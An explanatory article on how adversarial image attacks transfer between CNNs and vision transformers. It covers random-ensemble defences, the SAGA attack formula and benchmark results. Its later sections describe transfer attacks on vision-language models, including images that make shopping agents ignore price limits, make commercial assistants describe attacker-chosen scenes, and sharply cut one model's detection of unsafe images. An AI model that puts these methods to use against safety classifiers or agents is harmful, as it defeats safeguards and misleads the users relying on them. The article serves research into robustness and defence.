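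The difference between convolution and attention can't explain the whole table. BiTs and ResNets are both CNNs, yet attacks on BiTs fooled ResNets only 8 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10. Attacks on ViTs fooled BiTs three times as often as attacks on ResNets did. The ViTs and BiTs had the same kind of pre-training, which the CIFAR-10 ResNets lacked, so shared training data may matter as much as shared architecture. Image size also had an effect. Attacks on a ViT-L/16 that takes 224-pixel images fooled a 512-pixel version 64.5 per cent of the time, but attacks on the 512-pixel version fooled the 224-pixel one only 43.4 per cent of the time.

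### Choosing a network at random

Mahmood's team built a defence from one large ViT and one large BiT. For each image, the system picks one of the two at random and returns its answer. The team decided against accepting an answer only when both networks agree, because that raises false alarms on many clean images.

The two designs benefit differently from low transfer. Suppose an attacker fools each network on 30 per cent of images. A random choice between them fails on 30 per cent, whether or not the failures coincide. A system that requires agreement can fail only when both networks are fooled, which happens with probability

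p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

where p is each network's failure rate and ρ is the correlation between their failures. With independent failures (ρ = 0), both fail on 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 per cent of images. With ρ = 0.5 the figure is 19.5 per cent, and with ρ = 1 it is 30, so the second network adds nothing.

Choosing randomly between two networks helps when the attacker has prepared the attack for only one of them. On ImageNet, MIM fooled the ViT on every image, and 26.3 per cent of those images also fooled the BiT. If the system chose each network half the time, the attack would succeed (100 + 26.3)/2, or about 63 per cent of the time. If 90 per cent of the images also fooled the BiT, it would succeed 95 per cent of the time, and even if none did, it would succeed 50 per cent of the time.

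Mahmood's team tested the random pair against two black-box attacks. The first, RayS, submits up to 10,000 altered versions of an image and uses only the predicted labels. The pair's robust accuracy was higher than a single network's by 66.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 73 on CIFAR-100 and 32.1 on ImageNet. Its accuracy on clean images stayed high, at 98.2, 92.8 and 85.4 per cent respectively.

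Low transfer alone can't explain the two largest gains. In those cases, RayS succeeded on at most about a third of images, while an attack that always fooled one network and never the other would have succeeded on half. The random answers probably disrupted its search, since the same image could get a different label each time. An attacker who repeated each query and kept only changes that fooled the system every time might do much better.

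In the second attack, the attacker has all the training images, asks the system to label them and trains a substitute network on the answers. The attacker then runs MIM on the substitute and sends the altered images to the real system. On CIFAR-10, the random pair kept 57 per cent accuracy, 26.2 points more than a single network.

### Attacking both networks at once

An attacker who knows both networks can use their gradients together. Mahmood and colleagues call their version the Self-Attention Gradient Attack (SAGA). At each step it calculates

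G = a × ∂L₁/∂x + b × φ ⊙ ∂L₂/∂x

and moves each pixel according to the sign of G, as PGD does with a single gradient. L₁ and L₂ are the losses of the CNN and the ViT, a and b are weights that the attacker chooses, and φ is a map of how much attention the ViT gives each part of the image. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel.

The weights matter because the two gradients can differ greatly in size. Suppose that, at one pixel, the CNN's gradient is −1 and the ViT's, after multiplication by the attention map, is 0.001. With equal weights, the sum is negative, so the CNN's gradient determines the direction. With weights of 0.0002 for the CNN and 0.9998 for the ViT, the sum is about 0.0008, so the ViT's gradient determines it. Suitable weights let each network's gradient determine the direction at some of the image's pixels.

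With equal weights on CIFAR-10, SAGA cut the BiT's accuracy to 0.1 per cent but left the ViT's at 94.9. With weights of 0.0002 for the BiT and 0.9998 for the ViT, their accuracies were 24.7 and 27.3 per cent. SAGA therefore fooled a defence that picks one of the two at random 74 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent on CIFAR-100. For ImageNet, the paper reports 92 per cent in its text but 87 in its supplement. These rates are lower limits on what an attacker could achieve, since SAGA used the same preset weights for every image.

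### How far the gap has narrowed

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, tested more than 100 transfer attacks under common conditions. Most of them were made on ResNet-50 with a budget of 16/255. The table shows how often three of these attacks fooled other networks. MI-FGSM is another name for MIM.

| Attack made on ResNet-50 | VGG-16 (CNN) | Inception-v3 (CNN) | ViT | Swin (local attention) | Visformer (hybrid) |
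|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 28.1% | 26.2% |
| MEF | 95.3% | 91.4% | 68.4% | 88.3% | 88.7% |
| OPS | 98.8% | 98.7% | 90.6% | 96.3% | 97.1% |

MEF searches for changes that still work when the image is altered slightly further. OPS computes gradients under many random transformations and disturbances. Both make the attack less dependent on the peculiarities of ResNet-50, so it transfers better to other networks.

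Better attack methods closed most of the gap between VGG-16 and the ViT, which shrank from 43 points under MI-FGSM to 8 under OPS. The networks were the same in every row, so neither shared training data nor hybrid designs can explain the change. Making a basic attack on four CNNs together helped much less, and fooled the ViT only 32.2 per cent of the time.

Some of the ViT's advantage remains. Under OPS it classified 9.4 per cent of the images correctly, compared with 1.2 per cent for VGG-16. The gap is wider for targeted attacks, which must produce a particular wrong label. L2T, one of the strongest, succeeded on 80.5 per cent of images against VGG-16 and 41.5 per cent against the ViT. But it reached 84.3 per cent against Swin and 93.6 per cent against Visformer, so the remaining protection seems specific to the plain ViT and not a general effect of attention.

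Hybrid designs may therefore make transfer easier, but the evidence is mixed. All three attacks in the table, when made on ResNet-50, fooled Visformer more often than the plain ViT. In Mahmood's CIFAR-10 tests, however, attacks made on ResNets fooled a hybrid ViT on 9.7 per cent of images, only slightly more than the 8 to 9 per cent for the plain ViT-B/16.

With the best method, attacks made on a ViT now fool CNNs almost as often as they fool other transformers. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, LL2S, an attack that randomly varies a ViT's attention while computing gradients, fooled the four CNNs on 84 per cent of images on average and the other three transformers on 86 per cent. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Commonality-Oriented Gradient Optimization* (2025) also reports making attacks built on ViTs more effective against both architectures. *Latent Danger Zone* (2025) describes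 JAD, an attack designed to transfer in both directions, which ranked first or second for most pairs of networks tested.

*Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that attacks made on adversarially trained networks transfer better than those made on ordinary ones, including between CNNs and ViTs. Adversarial training may make a network rely less on features peculiar to it, so that attacks made on it are more likely to work on other networks.

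Some recent attacks transfer poorly from convolutional networks to transformers. *NAT* (2025) trained an attack against the neurons of VGG-16, a convolutional network. With one try per image, the attack succeeded on an average of 84.0 per cent of images across 16 architectures but only 25.0 per cent across seven transformers. Allowing 40 tries raised the figure for transformers to 53.5 per cent. In Go, an adversary trained only against a CNN won 2.5 per cent of its games against a transformer agent.

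### Shared training and vision-language models

Shared training data affects transfer, but no study shows that it narrowed the gap over time. Mahmood's results with substitute networks are one hint of the effect. When the attacker had 10 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training images, attacks made on a ViT substitute trained from scratch left the target ViT with 92.4 per cent accuracy. Attacks made on the same substitute, pre-trained on the collection used for the target, left it with 53.0 per cent. Those made on VGG-16, a CNN, left it with 84.4 per cent. Sharing an architecture was therefore not enough for attacks to transfer well, though a ViT trained from scratch on so few images was probably also a poor classifier.

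*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) studied attacks that make AI shopping agents ignore price limits. In a preliminary test, its attack succeeded 82 per cent of the time on CLIP's image network, but only 39 to 52 per cent on three other image networks. All four are ViTs, so the drop must come from differences other than architecture, such as training and size. In the same study, attack images made on one vision-language model fooled GPT-4o 13 or 16 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for images made on two models together.

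Newer attacks work more reliably on commercial models. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered images to make a model describe a different scene chosen by the attacker. They made the images using three CLIP ViTs, without querying the target models. With a budget of 16/255, the attack succeeded 77.1 per cent of the time on average across ten commercial models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1. An earlier attack using the same three CLIP networks averaged 36.2 per cent, so better methods account for this improvement too.

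The new attack matches the altered image to the target's picture and captions in several late layers of each CLIP network, whereas the earlier attack used only the last layer. It also randomly switches off parts of the networks and penalises changes that work on some networks but not others. Its success rate against six of the commercial models fell from 81.4 per cent to 47.7 per cent when the limit on pixel changes was lowered from 16/255 to 8/255. In a separate test, the attack cut the share of unsafe images that GPT-5.5 detected from 76.3 to 9.1 per cent.

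*Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) reports that images made on a single open model had success rates of about 67 per cent against the older Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o. None of these experiments measures transfer from CNNs to transformers, because Nie and colleagues started only from ViTs and the makers of most commercial models don't disclose their image networks. But an operator can't assume that keeping a model's design secret will stop attacks developed on other models.

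### When a mixture still helps

Mixing networks helps more when each one is already hard to attack. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues, 2022) combined networks with different defences, such as adversarial training and random changes to the image. On CIFAR-10, the best attack on one defence fooled the others only 21.6 per cent of the time on average.

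The choice of defence can be modelled as a game in which the defender sets how often to use each network, and the attacker knows all the networks but not which one will handle a given image. Suppose attack A fools the first network on 80 per cent of images and the second on 20 per cent, and attack B does the reverse. Either network alone can be fooled on 80 per cent of images, but using each half the time reduces this to 50 per cent for either attack. If a combined attack fools each network on 70 per cent of images, it also fools the mixture on 70 per cent, and most of the benefit of mixing disappears.

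Rathbun's team included such combined attacks, extending SAGA to defences that use randomness. They still report that mixed defences were 37.3 per cent more robust on CIFAR-10 than any single defence they tested, and 45.65 per cent more robust on Tiny ImageNet. Mixing can therefore improve robustness even when the attacker has full knowledge of the networks, at least against the attacks they tried.

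Using different architectures doesn't provide this protection by itself. Rathbun and colleagues also tested a defence in which one network alters each image and a second, trained on such alterations, classifies it. They paired a BiT with a ViT because attacks transfer poorly between them, but this version was only 8.6 per cent accurate under their attack, compared with 26.2 per cent for a version with two CNNs.

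Combining several networks of the same family is even riskier. On medical images, *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) found that attacks made on one ViT fooled other ViTs 91.1 to 93.4 per cent of the time, while attacks made on one CNN fooled other CNNs 72 to 82.4 per cent of the time. Combining two ViTs would therefore do little to stop an attacker who developed the attack on a third ViT.

A mixture of an ordinarily trained CNN and ViT helps only while the attacker lacks a good substitute for each. Both kinds of network are freely available, so an attacker could run SAGA on one of each and send the resulting images to the hidden system. Mahmood's substitute attack used only one network at a time, so the 57 per cent accuracy it left probably overstates how well the mixture would do against an attacker who uses both.
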